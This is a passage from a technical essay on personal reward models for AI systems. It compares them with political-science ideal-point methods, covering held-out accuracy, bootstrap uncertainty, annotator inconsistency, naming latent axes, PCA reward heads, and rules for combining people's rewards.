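Personal dimensions should be more useful for predicting policy choices, because people's political opinions differ and the options resemble those in a roll call. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) analyzed choices that 1,991 adult visitors to a Chilean website had made between pairs of policy proposals, drawn from a set of 90. They trained on each person's first 18 choices and tested on the next two, which gave 3,982 test choices.

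| Predictor | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More common position, A or B | 50.9% | 49.4–52.4% |
| Overall popularity of the proposals | 67.9% | 66.5–69.3% |
| Demographics and the two proposals | 68.7% | 67.2–70.1% |
| Two-dimensional map of people and proposals | 66.2% | 64.7–67.7% |

The popularity model is a Bradley–Terry model with one score per proposal, so it makes the same prediction for everyone. The map gives each person two coordinates but did slightly worse. The models' intervals overlap, but because both models were tested on the same choices, determining which is better requires an interval for the difference in their performance.

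This test also doesn't isolate the effect of the personal coordinates, because the map has no separate term for a proposal's popularity and must represent it through the proposal's position. Adding personal coordinates to the popularity model would give a fairer comparison.

The coordinates did contain information about people's politics. A classifier that used them together with demographics correctly told left-wing from right-wing participants 67.4% of the time when tested on 347 people not used to train it. Demographics alone gave 51.6%, and always guessing the larger group gave 57.3%. So a map can capture a political difference between people and still predict their choices no better than popularity does.

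Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also had language models play the participants, with each person's age, sex and political self-placement in the prompt. When they applied the same kind of classifier to the choices of one model, Qwen3-32B, it recovered the self-placement 92.5% of the time, far more often than with human choices. Yet the model's choices matched the actual person's only 52.3% of the time. With the self-placement removed from the prompt, the classifier recovered it 53.9% of the time, and the match with the person's choices rose to 56.0%. The model had reproduced the axis it was given, so a clear dimension in simulated choices is poor evidence of a dimension among people.

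Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's French and Brazilian data contained another potential leak, because the published files always list the chosen proposal first. A program that always picked the first proposal would have agreed with every participant. They avoided this by reordering the proposals by identification number before fitting their maps.

### Uncertainty about people, items and fits

An accuracy figure can vary with the people in the sample, the items they judged or the random start of the fitting program. Repeating the fit with different seeds on the same data split measures only the variation from the random start, though even that can be substantial. While tuning their model, Eldagla and colleagues found that the starting values alone moved validation accuracy by about 3 points, whereas the settings they were comparing differed by around 0.1 points. They therefore started every configuration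 from the same values.

A researcher can use a bootstrap to estimate how much the result depends on which annotators were sampled. Each round draws a new sample of annotators with replacement, keeps each person's choices together and recomputes the result. The spread of results over many rounds gives an interval. Resampling individual choices instead would usually make the interval too narrow.

Uncertainty about items can be much larger than uncertainty about people. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia measured how often Qwen3-32B chose the same proposal after they swapped the order of the two options. When the prompt left out self-placement, the model did so 68.8% of the time. Resampling only people gave an interval of 68.3% to 69.3%, while resampling both people and proposals gave an interval of 62.8% to 74.7%. Developers who resample only annotators may be similarly overconfident about how a reward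 model will perform on new prompts.

Errors in the shared parameters also affect personal estimates. NOMINATE treats the roll-call parameters as exact, so it understates the uncertainty about legislators' positions. Lewis and Poole (2003) measured by how much in *Measuring Bias and Uncertainty in Ideal Point Estimates via the Parametric Bootstrap*. They fitted the model and used its probabilities to simulate a new set of votes. They then refitted all the parameters to the simulated votes and rotated the new positions to match the original ones. They repeated the simulation, refitting and rotation 1,000 times.

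In the 90th Senate, NOMINATE's own standard errors on the first dimension were about half as large as the simulated ones. A developer who treats V as exact when computing errors for personal weights makes the same mistake. The parametric bootstrap avoids this mistake, but it assumes that the fitted model is correct, so it can't reveal errors caused by a poor embedding or a missing dimension.

### How consistently annotators judge

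Personal weights can predict new choices only if people are reasonably consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared ratings that the same PRISM annotator gave to nearly identical exchanges. Of 683 pairs of ratings, 20% differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median share per annotator was 56%. The pooled figure gives more weight to people with many near-duplicates, so it does not describe a typical annotator. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100.

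In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, 36% of rating pairs were inconsistent by the same standard. The prompts in each pair were similar but not identical, so some of the differences in ratings may be justified. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, so inconsistency is not just random noise around a person's values. Someone fitting a personal reward model could mistake careless rating for a stable tolerance of harmful content.

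Ratings may exaggerate how inconsistent people are when they choose between two responses. If someone rates more generously one day than another, the ratings of both responses rise together and the choice between them stays the same. The relevant measure for a reward model is how often people make the same choice when they see a pair again.

This repeat rate limits the accuracy of any model. Suppose a person chooses A with probability p each time, independently. Two answers agree with probability c = p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Expressed in terms of c, the limit is

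highest possible accuracy = ½ + ½√(2c − 1)

If the repeat rate varies between pairs, its average gives an upper bound on accuracy. A repeat rate of 80% limits accuracy to 89%, and one of 60% limits it to 72%. The shared direction already predicts about 67% of choices in Community Alignment, so a model could improve on it by at most about 5 points at a repeat rate of 60%, or about 22 points at 80%. This is another reason to collect repeated comparisons.

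## Naming the recovered axes

The fitted model returns coordinates and discrimination vectors, which a researcher interprets to give each axis a name, such as "left–right" or "formality". The name is a hypothesis about why people at one end of the axis choose differently from people at the other. Held-out accuracy cannot test this hypothesis, because the predictions stay the same whatever the researcher calls the axis.

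### A procedure for naming

1. Fix the rotation and sign, and state what fixed them. If nothing in the data singles out the axes, only the subspace deserves a description.
2. Read the items with the largest discrimination at both ends of the axis, and also some with discrimination near zero. A good label has to explain why those don't load.
3. Write down which new items should load on the axis, and in which direction, before estimating them.
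4. Compare people's positions with measures that do not come from the same choices.
5. Look for rival labels, and for people or items on which the rivals disagree.

Naming often stops at step 2, which is risky because a reader can find something in common among almost any 20 response pairs. Step 3 is an easy safeguard in which someone who knows only the label predicts which response in each of 20 new pairs will score higher on the axis. Guessing would get 16 or more right only 0.6% of the time. Jackman's second dimension in the 105th Senate passed an informal version of this test, since trade votes loaded on it without any special prior.

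Step 5 matters because plausible labels tend to be correlated. Say an axis has a correlation of 0.5 with how traditional a response is and 0.7 with its length, and traditional responses tend to be longer (a correlation of 0.6). The correlation between the axis and tradition, holding length constant, is

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.14

A researcher who never considered length would have reported a value dimension.

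### Left and right in the House of Commons

Political scientists usually call the first dimension of voting in Congress left–right, but reading votes in the modern House of Commons the same way gave misleading rankings. Spirling and McLean (2006), in *UK OC OK?*, ranked MPs using Optimal Classification, which orders legislators so as to misclassify as few votes as possible. In Tony Blair's first parliament, the method placed Giles Radice furthest left among Labour MPs and Bernie Grant furthest right, as Cowley recalls in *The Professor Will See You Now*. Radice was an early party modernizer and a Blair loyalist, while Grant belonged to the party's left.

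Other scaling methods made the same mistake. Spirling and Quinn (2009), in *Identifying Intra-Party Voting Blocs in the UK House of Commons*, compared three of them on the votes of Labour and Conservative MPs from 1997 to 2001. Lower numbers should mean further left:

| MP | Known position | Optimal Classification (rank) | NOMINATE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giles Radice | Labour loyalist | 8.5 | −0.90 | −0.14 |
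| John Prescott | Labour loyalist | 304 | −0.85 | −0.14 |
| Dennis Skinner | Labour left-wing rebel | 399 | −0.60 | −0.13 |
| Jeremy Corbyn | Labour left-wing rebel | 419 | −0.56 | −0.12 |
| William Hague | Conservative leader | 535.5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Party leaders tell their MPs how to vote on about 99% of British roll calls, and the opposition nearly always votes against the government. A Labour MP who rebels against a Labour government because a bill spends too little therefore votes with Conservatives who think it spends too much. A handful of votes distorted Ocasio-Cortez's scores in the same way, but in Britain the problem affects the whole record.

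Changing the axes can't fix the ranking. Reversing the single axis would put Hague on the left but still leave Corbyn between him and the loyalists. The problem is already in the raw votes, since Corbyn's voting record is slightly closer to Hague's (a distance of 33.7) than Prescott's is (34.4).

"Support for the government" is a much better label, because it predicts the order loyalist, rebel, opposition. Hix and Noury (2016), in *Government-Opposition or Left-Right?*, reach the same conclusion with a two-dimensional model of the 1997–2001 House. The model's first dimension separates government from opposition, and its second seems to separate left from right within the opposition. A single dimension removes 92% of the errors that the majority rule makes, so the axis fits extremely well whichever label is used.

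Hix and Noury scaled 16 legislatures and found that the division between government and opposition explains most voting in most of them. They could distinguish this division from the one between left and right only where a party's left–right position doesn't already determine whether it governs. In the US House of 1993–95, where one of two parties was in control, both divisions group nearly all members the same way. The Czech Republic is more informative. Under a minority government, which had to find partners issue by issue, the parties lined up from left to right on the first dimension. When a majority coalition took over, the structure of voting changed considerably, although the party system and the rules of the legislature stayed largely the same. The correct name for a dimension can therefore change from one period to the next.

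### Ideology and loyalty in Congress

American parties are less disciplined, but their influence raises a similar problem. Clinton writes a legislator's estimated position as x* = x + p, where x is the position the legislator would take freely and p is the effect of pressure. A senator with x = 0.2 and p = 0.3 votes like one with x = 0.5 and p = 0, so researchers cannot tell them apart from their votes. Pressure can also differ between legislators and between votes, so researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant. Some votes reflect procedure rather than policy or pressure. For example, Senate majority leaders sometimes join the winning side against their own party so they can bring a lost question back, which distorts how extreme they appear.

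Outside measures help name an axis only if the researcher checks their correlation with it within each party. Suppose two measures both average −2 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans, and vary independently within each party with a variance of 1. Their overall correlation is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, entirely because both separate the parties.

Real measures come close to this. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) compares NOMINATE with positions estimated from campaign donations and from the policy platforms on candidates' websites. The three measures correlate strongly across all candidates for the House, but among Democrats the correlation between NOMINATE and the donation measure is 0.017.

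The choice of measure affects substantive conclusions. Meisels and colleagues tested whether Democrats closer to the center vote against their party more often, measuring disloyalty as the logarithm of the share of disloyal votes. The coefficient on a Democrat's position was 0.73 with NOMINATE, 0.21 with platforms and 0.04 with donations. NOMINATE gives the largest effect partly because it estimates moderation from the same votes that define disloyalty. If we call its first dimension "ideology", the finding that ideology predicts loyalty is partly circular.

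Meisels and colleagues propose a consensus measure that preserves the distances between candidates on which the three sources agree. This removes quirks specific to one source, but anything that affects all three, such as strength of partisanship, remains. They take no position on whether the consensus represents sincere beliefs, strategy or partisanship.

The second dimension of congressional voting needs different names in different periods. Poole and Rosenthal associate it with slavery before the Civil War and with civil rights in the middle of the twentieth century, when it separated northern from southern Democrats. It lost much of its importance as the parties realigned, and in Jackman's analysis of the 1997–98 Senate it mainly concerned trade. "Second" describes its rank in explaining votes, so a senator in 1960 and a senator in 1998 with the same second coordinate may have nothing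 in common. Similarly, if developers retrain a reward model on new comparisons and keep the old labels, those labels may no longer describe the dimensions they are attached to.

### Regressing positions on outside measures

To compare several candidate labels at once, a researcher can regress the recovered positions on an outside measure of each label. Each coefficient then shows how strongly one measure is associated with the axis when the others are held constant.

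In *Dimensions of Politics in the European Parliament*, Hix, Noury and Roland (2005) analysed every roll call from 1979 to 2001, more than 12,000 votes by over 2,000 members. To identify the dimensions, they regressed the NOMINATE positions on measures of national parties' policy positions drawn from sources other than the votes. The first dimension was the left–right divide familiar from national politics, although earlier work had given them good reason to expect an axis running from more to less European integration.

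The second dimension at first appeared to reflect positions on European integration. Closer analysis showed that it also separated parties that held office in the EU's executive bodies from those that did not. The working paper's abstract describes it as a conflict between government and opposition, and the published version, *Dimensions of Politics in the European Parliament* (2006), adds party positions on integration. This mix of two conflicts is a good result, and a single-word name would have hidden it.

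The outside measures can be wrong too. Cowley describes a survey that asks local councillors to place their MPs from left to right. It avoids the problem with rebels, but councillors compare MPs with others nearby. Rebecca Harris probably looks more left-wing than she is because the other MPs near her in Essex are very conservative. Councillors also seem to assume that ethnic minority MPs are further left than they are. Outside measures are therefore most convincing when their likely errors differ from those of the votes.

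### A middle position can hide strong opinions

Even when an axis has the right name, a person's position on it can be misread. David Broockman argued in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016) that a citizen who holds some very liberal and some very conservative views can receive the same score as one who is moderate on everything. He argued that such scales measure how consistently a person takes one side, not how extreme the person's views are.

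Suppose a survey asks whether people support a large expansion of government and whether they support a large cut on each of four issues. A moderate opposes all eight proposals. Someone with mixed views supports large expansions on two issues and large cuts on the other two. If we count support for an expansion or opposition to a cut as a left-wing answer, both people give four left-wing and four right-wing answers. In a logistic model where every question has the same discrimination, the estimated position depends only on this count, so both people receive the same score.

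The two people's patterns of answers still differ. If a person at the center rejects each proposal with probability 88%, the model makes the moderate's eight answers about 3,000 times as likely as the other person's. A researcher can tell the two apart by reporting how well the model fits each individual, along with the position. This requires questions that split people at different points. If the survey had asked only one evenly balanced question per issue, both people could have given identical answers.

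Anthony Fowler and colleagues used such patterns in *Moderates* (2023), a reply to this line of argument. Their model allows for people whose answers follow a common left–right dimension, people whose opinions do not follow it, and people who answer carelessly. They estimate that many people who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers really are near the middle of the common dimension. But Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan found stable, issue-specific opinions, which suggests that many mixed answers reflect real views. Both can be true, since the dispute is mainly about how many people of each kind there are. Either way, a middle score alone doesn't show that someone is a moderate.

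The counterpart for annotators is a weight near zero. An annotator who wants formal letters and casual recipes may get a weight of zero on formality even though they care about it.

### Principal components of response text

Some researchers read value dimensions directly from the embeddings. The clearest example is the Decomposed Reward Models in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). For each of 550,000 comparisons, Luo and colleagues subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, the perpendicular direction with the next most variation, and so on. Each direction becomes a separate reward, or "head", giving 2,048 or 4,096 heads depending on the network.

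To find out what the heads mean, they tested the first 100 on benchmarks with labeled attributes. These are some of the results for a small Gemma model:

| Attribute | Ordinary reward | Best of 100 heads | Which head |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigor | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |
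| Humor | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the heads are interpretable and capture diverse preferences. Chance doesn't explain the high scores, since the best of 100 heads guessing at random on 80 examples would be right about 64% of the time. But accuracy alone doesn't give each head a unique name, because the same head can be the most accurate on several attributes. Head 9 is the most accurate on both humor and user-friendliness, and head 12 on both storytelling and creativity. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each head by hand.

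They also combined the 100 heads, using five examples of an attribute to set the weights. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% for the ordinary reward to 90.0%. One hundred random directions, which have no meaning, reached 84.8% in the same test. With a larger Llama model, the best random directions produced a little over a third of the improvement that the principal components did. The principal components work better than random directions, but much of the gain comes from having many directions to combine.

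The components also depend very little on what people chose. PCA uses the covariance matrix, which is the average of zzᵀ over the embedding differences z, after subtracting their mean. If an annotator had picked the other response, z would become −z, and

(−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ

The choices affect only the mean, which PCA subtracts. If the mean is small compared with the spread, we could replace every choice with a coin flip and get nearly the same axes.

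Luo and colleagues motivate PCA with an approximation to the Bradley–Terry model. They write 1 − σ(t) ≈ ½ + ct for small t, and find that the best reward direction w satisfies Σw = (2λ/c)w, where Σ is the covariance matrix and λ > 0 is the strength of a penalty. This would make w a principal component if c were positive, but c is −¼. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. This is expected, because once the average difference between chosen and rejected responses is removed, neither end of any direction is preferred on average.

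Even a feature that clearly affects choices may not be one that people disagree about. When two responses differ by Δ on a feature, the variance between people in the resulting reward difference is Δ² times the variance of their weights. Here is a made-up example:

| Feature | Average Δ² | Variance of weights | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Formality | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
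| Religious content | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

PCA on the responses would put length first, although everyone values it equally, and religious content last, although it divides people most. The training data could not have corrected this, because they combine sources such as HH, which doesn't link choices to annotators, and UltraFeedback, which GPT labeled. To find dimensions of disagreement, a developer should instead apply PCA to each person's departure from the shared direction, as Eldagla and colleagues recommend.

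### When two models define a concept differently

A developer can also name a direction by comparing it with directions whose meaning is supposedly known. Eldagla and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differ in one concept, such as confidence. They took the average embedding difference over the pairs as the concept's direction and used cosine similarity to measure its alignment with the shared direction.

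In Community Alignment, the shared direction aligned with 7 of 11 concepts more closely than random directions did. The largest cosines were 0.077 for confidence, 0.065 for helpfulness and 0.062 for fluency. When Eldagla and colleagues flipped the choices at random and refitted the model, no concept aligned more closely than random directions, so the method itself does not produce the alignments. But even the largest cosine accounts for only 0.6% of the direction's squared length, so "confidence" would be a poor name for the direction.

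They then generated examples for six concepts twice, with identical prompts but different language models. For each model they also compared directions from two halves of its examples, to see how much disagreement random variation would cause:

| Concept | Cosine between the two models | Cosine between halves, for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.25 | 0.85, 0.95 |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.97, 0.95 |
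| Fluency | 0.78 | 0.97, 0.94 |
| Diversity | 0.83 | 0.96, 0.99 |
| Formatting | 0.93 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| Creativity | 0.95 | 0.96, 0.98 |

The mean cosine between models was 0.667, compared with about 0.95 between halves. The two directions for repetition pointed in opposite ways, although both sets of examples looked correct on inspection. A reward model could therefore appear to encourage or discourage repetition depending on which model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues advise developers to report which model they used or to average over several. When they repeated the alignment test with the second model's directions, the concepts stayed in the same order, but diversity no longer passed.

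Different names can also refer to nearly the same direction. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, and by one measure the 11 concepts amounted to about three and a half independent ones. An axis that aligned with "values" would align almost as well with "safety", so its name would depend on which concepts the developer had listed.

Scores are again a safer guide than vectors. In Community Alignment, the shared direction and Skywork's original reward direction gave scores on held-out pairs that had a correlation of 0.75, even though the cosine between the directions was only 0.05. The directions also shared only two of their 50 strongest features in a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks embeddings into simpler parts, so someone who named them from those features would describe two unrelated rewards. A better way to test a name is to have people rate how much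 the two responses in each pair differ on the named concept, then correlate those ratings with the differences in score on the axis.

### Starting from the names

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) reverse the usual order by naming the dimensions before finding their axes. A language model reads pairs of options and lists reasons to choose each one. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of both ends. It then judges which option in a pair is higher on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in embedding space that best matches those judgments.

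After each choice, participants see up to three inferences about their preferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and can remove them or change their strength. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies, each making 20 choices. Without any edits, ten named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. They also did at least as well as ten principal components, so using readable names did not reduce accuracy.

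Edits brought smaller gains in accuracy. For dilemmas, removing wrong inferences added 4.5 points and adjusting the strength of inferences added 2.3. For movies, adjusting strength added 2.6 points, but removing inferences changed accuracy by −0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants still clearly preferred the movie profiles that reflected their removals. A person's agreement with a label is therefore weak evidence that the label predicts their choices.

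Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced 15 dimensions for language model responses but did not test them on people. These dimensions overlap more than the ones for moral dilemmas and capture less of the variance in embedding differences (6% compared with 15%). The method does not show that people differ on a dimension. A language model can score responses for "sustainability" even if no annotator cares about it, just as models playing Chilean voters reproduced the political axis in their prompts.

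### Values and style

Most of the named dimensions so far concern how a response is written or how useful it is:

| Source | Style and usefulness | Closer to values |
|---|---|---|
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, proposed dimensions | Conciseness, structure, clarity, formality, depth, descriptiveness, creativity, actionability, practicality, efficiency | Sustainability, community focus |
| Luo and colleagues, benchmark attributes | User-friendliness, storytelling, linguistic creativity, scientific rigor, humor | Safety |
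| Eldagla and colleagues, concepts aligned with the shared direction | Confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity, formatting, factuality, less repetition | None |

Three of the 15 proposed dimensions (emotional resonance, historical context and authenticity) could go in either column. Eldagla and colleagues tested "safety" and "values", but neither passed. The 21 categories from Chatbot Arena are similar, with clarity and thoroughness at the top. This doesn't show that people care more about style than about values, because the responses they compare often express similar values.

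The wording of a label can make a stylistic preference look like a value. The language model that Wojtowicz and colleagues used described a person who likes concise responses as "someone who values efficiency and time-saving". But the person's choices may show only that they pick shorter text, perhaps because they read on a phone or in a second language.

To justify calling an axis a value, a developer could start with crossed pairs, which vary content and length independently. For the user who writes about a loss, the four replies would be religious and short, religious and long, secular and short, and secular and long. If the axis score changes by 1.2 between religious and secular replies and by 0.1 between short and long ones, the axis follows content. If the numbers are reversed, it measures length, even if many of the items with the largest discrimination were religious replies.

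The topics on which an axis predicts choices also help to name it. A preference for short text should affect choices between answers about code as well as answers about grief. Respect for tradition should affect choices between answers about weddings, raising children and caring for parents, but have little effect when the answers are about code. An axis that predicts choices only when the prompt mentions religion may reflect an interest in that topic.

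The developer also needs evidence about the annotators. They could answer established survey questions about the value before they see any responses, and their answers should predict their weights within countries and age groups, not only between them. The weights should be similar when the same annotators return weeks later. A more demanding test is whether annotators still choose the response that expresses the value when that response is less clear or less well written than the alternative.

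Some preferences about style do come from values. An annotator may want plain language because they believe experts should not talk down to people. The written explanations in Community Alignment could help identify such cases, although people don't always know why they chose something. Without such evidence, it is better to name an axis after what changes in the text, such as "shorter responses" or "more religious language", than after the annotator's motive.

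## Building a reward from the recovered dimensions

Once a developer has named a few dimensions, they can define the training target in terms of them, for example by giving every axis equal weight or requiring a minimum score on each. Training needs one number per response, or at least a winner among several responses, while the fitted model supplies K scores for each response and K weights for each person. Only some ways of combining these numbers give the same answer whatever axes the fitting program returns.

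### Rules that depend on the axes

Suppose response A scores 2 on both of two axes, while B scores 3 on the first and 0 on the second. One annotator has weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes A's scores to (0, 2.83), B's scores to (2.12, 2.12), and the weights to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each annotator's rewards stay the same. The first, for instance, still gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 3. These are the results under four rules:

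| Rule | Original axes | Axes turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on each axis | A, 4 to 3 | B, 4.24 to 2.83 |
| Minimum over the axes | A, 2 to 0 | B, 2.12 to 0 |
| Sum, with the first axis capped at 1 | A, 3 to 1 | B, 3.12 to 2.83 |
| Average personal reward | A, 2 to 1.5 | A, 2 to 1.5 |

The first three rules reverse the ranking when we switch from one set of axes to the other, although both sets predict the same choices for everyone. The average reward stays the same because the weights rotate with the scores.

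Even with the rotation fixed, the ranking under equal weights depends on the units of each axis. If we keep the original axes but measure the second in units four times as large, A's total falls to 2.5 and B's stays at 3. Giving each axis the same variance over a set of responses removes this problem, but the ranking then depends on which responses are in the set.

A rule about one axis makes sense if the developer has a reason for choosing that axis that is independent of the fit. To cap medical risk, for example, a developer could have doctors write pairs of responses that differ only in risk and use the average embedding difference as the risk direction. The cap then applies to a fixed direction in embedding space that doesn't depend on V. The developer would still have to say who wrote the pairs, since the direction can depend on the writer.

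### Adding up rewards from different people

Averaging personal rewards avoids the problem with axes but requires everyone's rewards to be on a common scale. Suppose one person's rewards for A and B are 2 and 0, and another's are 0 and 1. The average is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A wins. If we triple the second person's rewards, the average for B rises to 1.5, and B wins.

The choices seem to rule out tripling, because a reward gap of 1 means that the second person picks B 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. But this assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If person *u* has true utilities U_u and noise of scale s_u, then

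P(u prefers A to B) = σ((U_u(A) − U_u(B))/s_u)

and the fitted reward is U_u/s_u, which mixes strength of preference with consistency of choice. Someone who cares three times as much and chooses three times as erratically produces the same data.

Adding up fitted rewards therefore gives more influence to people who choose consistently. A careful annotator who cares little about which response wins can outweigh a hurried one who cares a lot. Penalties on large weights have a similar effect, because they shrink the fitted rewards most for people who made few comparisons.

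Consistency also matters when a developer trains on everyone's choices together. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally large groups. One group's rewards for the responses are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. The second response has a higher average reward than the first (5 against 4.5), but direct preference optimization on the pooled choices ranks the first above the second. Doubling the noise in everyone's choices while keeping the rewards the same reverses that order.

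They also prove that, under mild conditions, only an average of personal rewards, possibly with unequal weights, gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices. This excludes the max-min rule, which picks the response whose least satisfied person is best off. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's choices, but it can change the max-min winner. In the example above, adding 1 to the second person's rewards makes A win under max-min, while adding 5 to the first person's rewards makes B win. Either change raises the average equally for both responses, so their ranking stays the same. However, the proof assumes the noise is known and equal for everyone, so it covers shifts in a person's rewards but not changes in their scale.

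### Legislators who are hard to predict

Roll-call researchers have the same difficulty with legislators whose votes follow local interests or personal quirks. The usual models assume that all legislators respond equally to the latent dimensions. In *Unpredictable Voters in Ideal Point Estimation* (2017), Lauderdale drops this assumption and lets the amount of error differ between legislators. If legislator *i* has noise of scale σᵢ, the probability of a yea becomes

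P(yea) = F((β·x − α)/σᵢ)

On the spending bill with β = 2 and α = 1, a legislator at 2 with three times the usual logistic noise votes yea with probability 73%, and so does a legislator at 1 with ordinary noise. A standard model could therefore mistake unpredictability for moderation. Other votes help separate the two. On a bill with β = 2 and α = 5, the unpredictable legislator votes yea 42% of the time and the moderate only 5%. In Lauderdale's simulations, a model that also estimates each legislator's noise recovered their relative positions better than the standard models did.

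But σᵢ still doesn't measure strength of preference. A large value can mean either that a legislator votes erratically or that they care little about the policies at stake, because only the ratio of noise to strength affects the votes. The model helps to put legislators in the right order, but we can't use it to measure how much each would gain or lose from a bill.

It would also be harder to apply to a personal reward model. Lauderdale's model can separate σᵢ from position because α is the same for everyone, so a legislator who responds weakly to α must have a large σᵢ. In a personal reward model, all the weights can vary from person to person, so they absorb the noise scale. A developer could fix the scale by assuming that everyone cares equally about, say, factual accuracy. An annotator with half the usual weight on accuracy would then count as twice as noisy. But this is an assumption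 about values, and the developer couldn't test it with the comparisons.

### Extra data that could fix the scale

One proposal is to ask about single responses as well as pairs. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a model in which judgments of a response vary normally around a mean r with standard deviation s. The probability of choosing the first of two responses is

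Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no probability, and neither does adding a constant to every mean.

To fix both, they add labels for whether a response clears a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If the probabilities of clearing them are Φ(z₁) and Φ(z₂), then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂)

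r = τ₁ + s·z₁

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. Another response that clears them 98% and 50% of the time has s = 1 and r = 1. Choices between the two responses would split evenly and wouldn't show that opinions of the first vary more.

With enough threshold judgments from each annotator, a developer could try to use the distance between the two thresholds as a common unit for everyone's rewards. That would settle whether the second person's gap between A and B is 1 or 3, but only if the thresholds mean the same thing to everyone. People who rarely call anything "good" may have higher standards or weaker feelings, and the developer can't tell which from their labels.

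Existing preference datasets rarely include threshold labels, so Fang and colleagues made their own by scoring each response with another reward model or a language-model judge and cutting the scores at two quantiles. Their method predicted preferences better than the alternatives on four datasets with divided opinions, and language models trained on the rewards also improved. But such labels put the rewards on the scoring model's scale and contain no information about how strongly any particular person feels.

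Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is, since people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses them to rank a person's choices by strength. Because some annotators are faster than others, the method compares times only within a group that should be uniform, such as one annotator's choices. In simulations where each group had its own speed, it matched the performance of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data. The method can show which of a person's preferences are strongest, but it can't compare strength between people because it compares times only within groups.

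A developer without such data has to choose a scale. One option is to divide each person's rewards by the standard deviation of those rewards over a fixed set of responses. This is better than dividing by the length of w_u, which changes when an axis is stretched. If the set is A and B, the two people in the example have equal and opposite gaps, so the responses tie. Equal scales give everyone a similar say, including people who barely care about the outcome. That may be fair, but it is the developer's decision rather than a finding about the annotators.

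### Letting a simulated jury vote

Voting avoids the need for a common scale, because a person's ranking of the responses stays the same when we triple that person's rewards. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes using personal reward models as voters. The developer first fits these models with a shared basis, as in *LoRe*, but allows negative weights. When a prompt arrives, the language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of these reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To keep up as values change, the developer asks new people some of the original questions, fits their weights without changing the basis, and adds them to the pool of jurors.

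Freedman tried this on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The basis was six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each response had a rating from −2 to 2 on each concern. Freedman set the distribution of weights for each century by hand so that, for instance, most 16th-century jurors valued authority and purity, and most 21st-century jurors valued equality. The weights fitted to the jurors' simulated choices ordered 86–91% of response pairs the same way as the jurors' true weights.

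Juries of 30 then voted on three questions under four rules. Plurality counts first choices, and instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest. Borda gives points for every place in a juror's ranking, and Copeland counts how many other responses each one beats by majority. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in 7 of 9 cases. For juries drawn equally from all three centuries, they agreed on only one question. The table lists the response that won most often over 200 random draws of the mixed jury:

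| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On the first two questions, plurality and instant runoff chose the response that all-16th-century juries had favored, while Borda and Copeland chose the favorite of the 20th-century juries. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the others did, and rules that give the most weight to first choices favor a united bloc. The winner also depended on which jurors were drawn. On the marriage question, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of the draws.

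So the developer must choose a voting rule instead of a scale, and that choice can matter just as much. Freedman prefers instant runoff because adding a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change its result, and language models often produce several similar responses. All four rules ignore how strongly jurors feel, so two people with a slight preference can outvote one with a great deal at stake.

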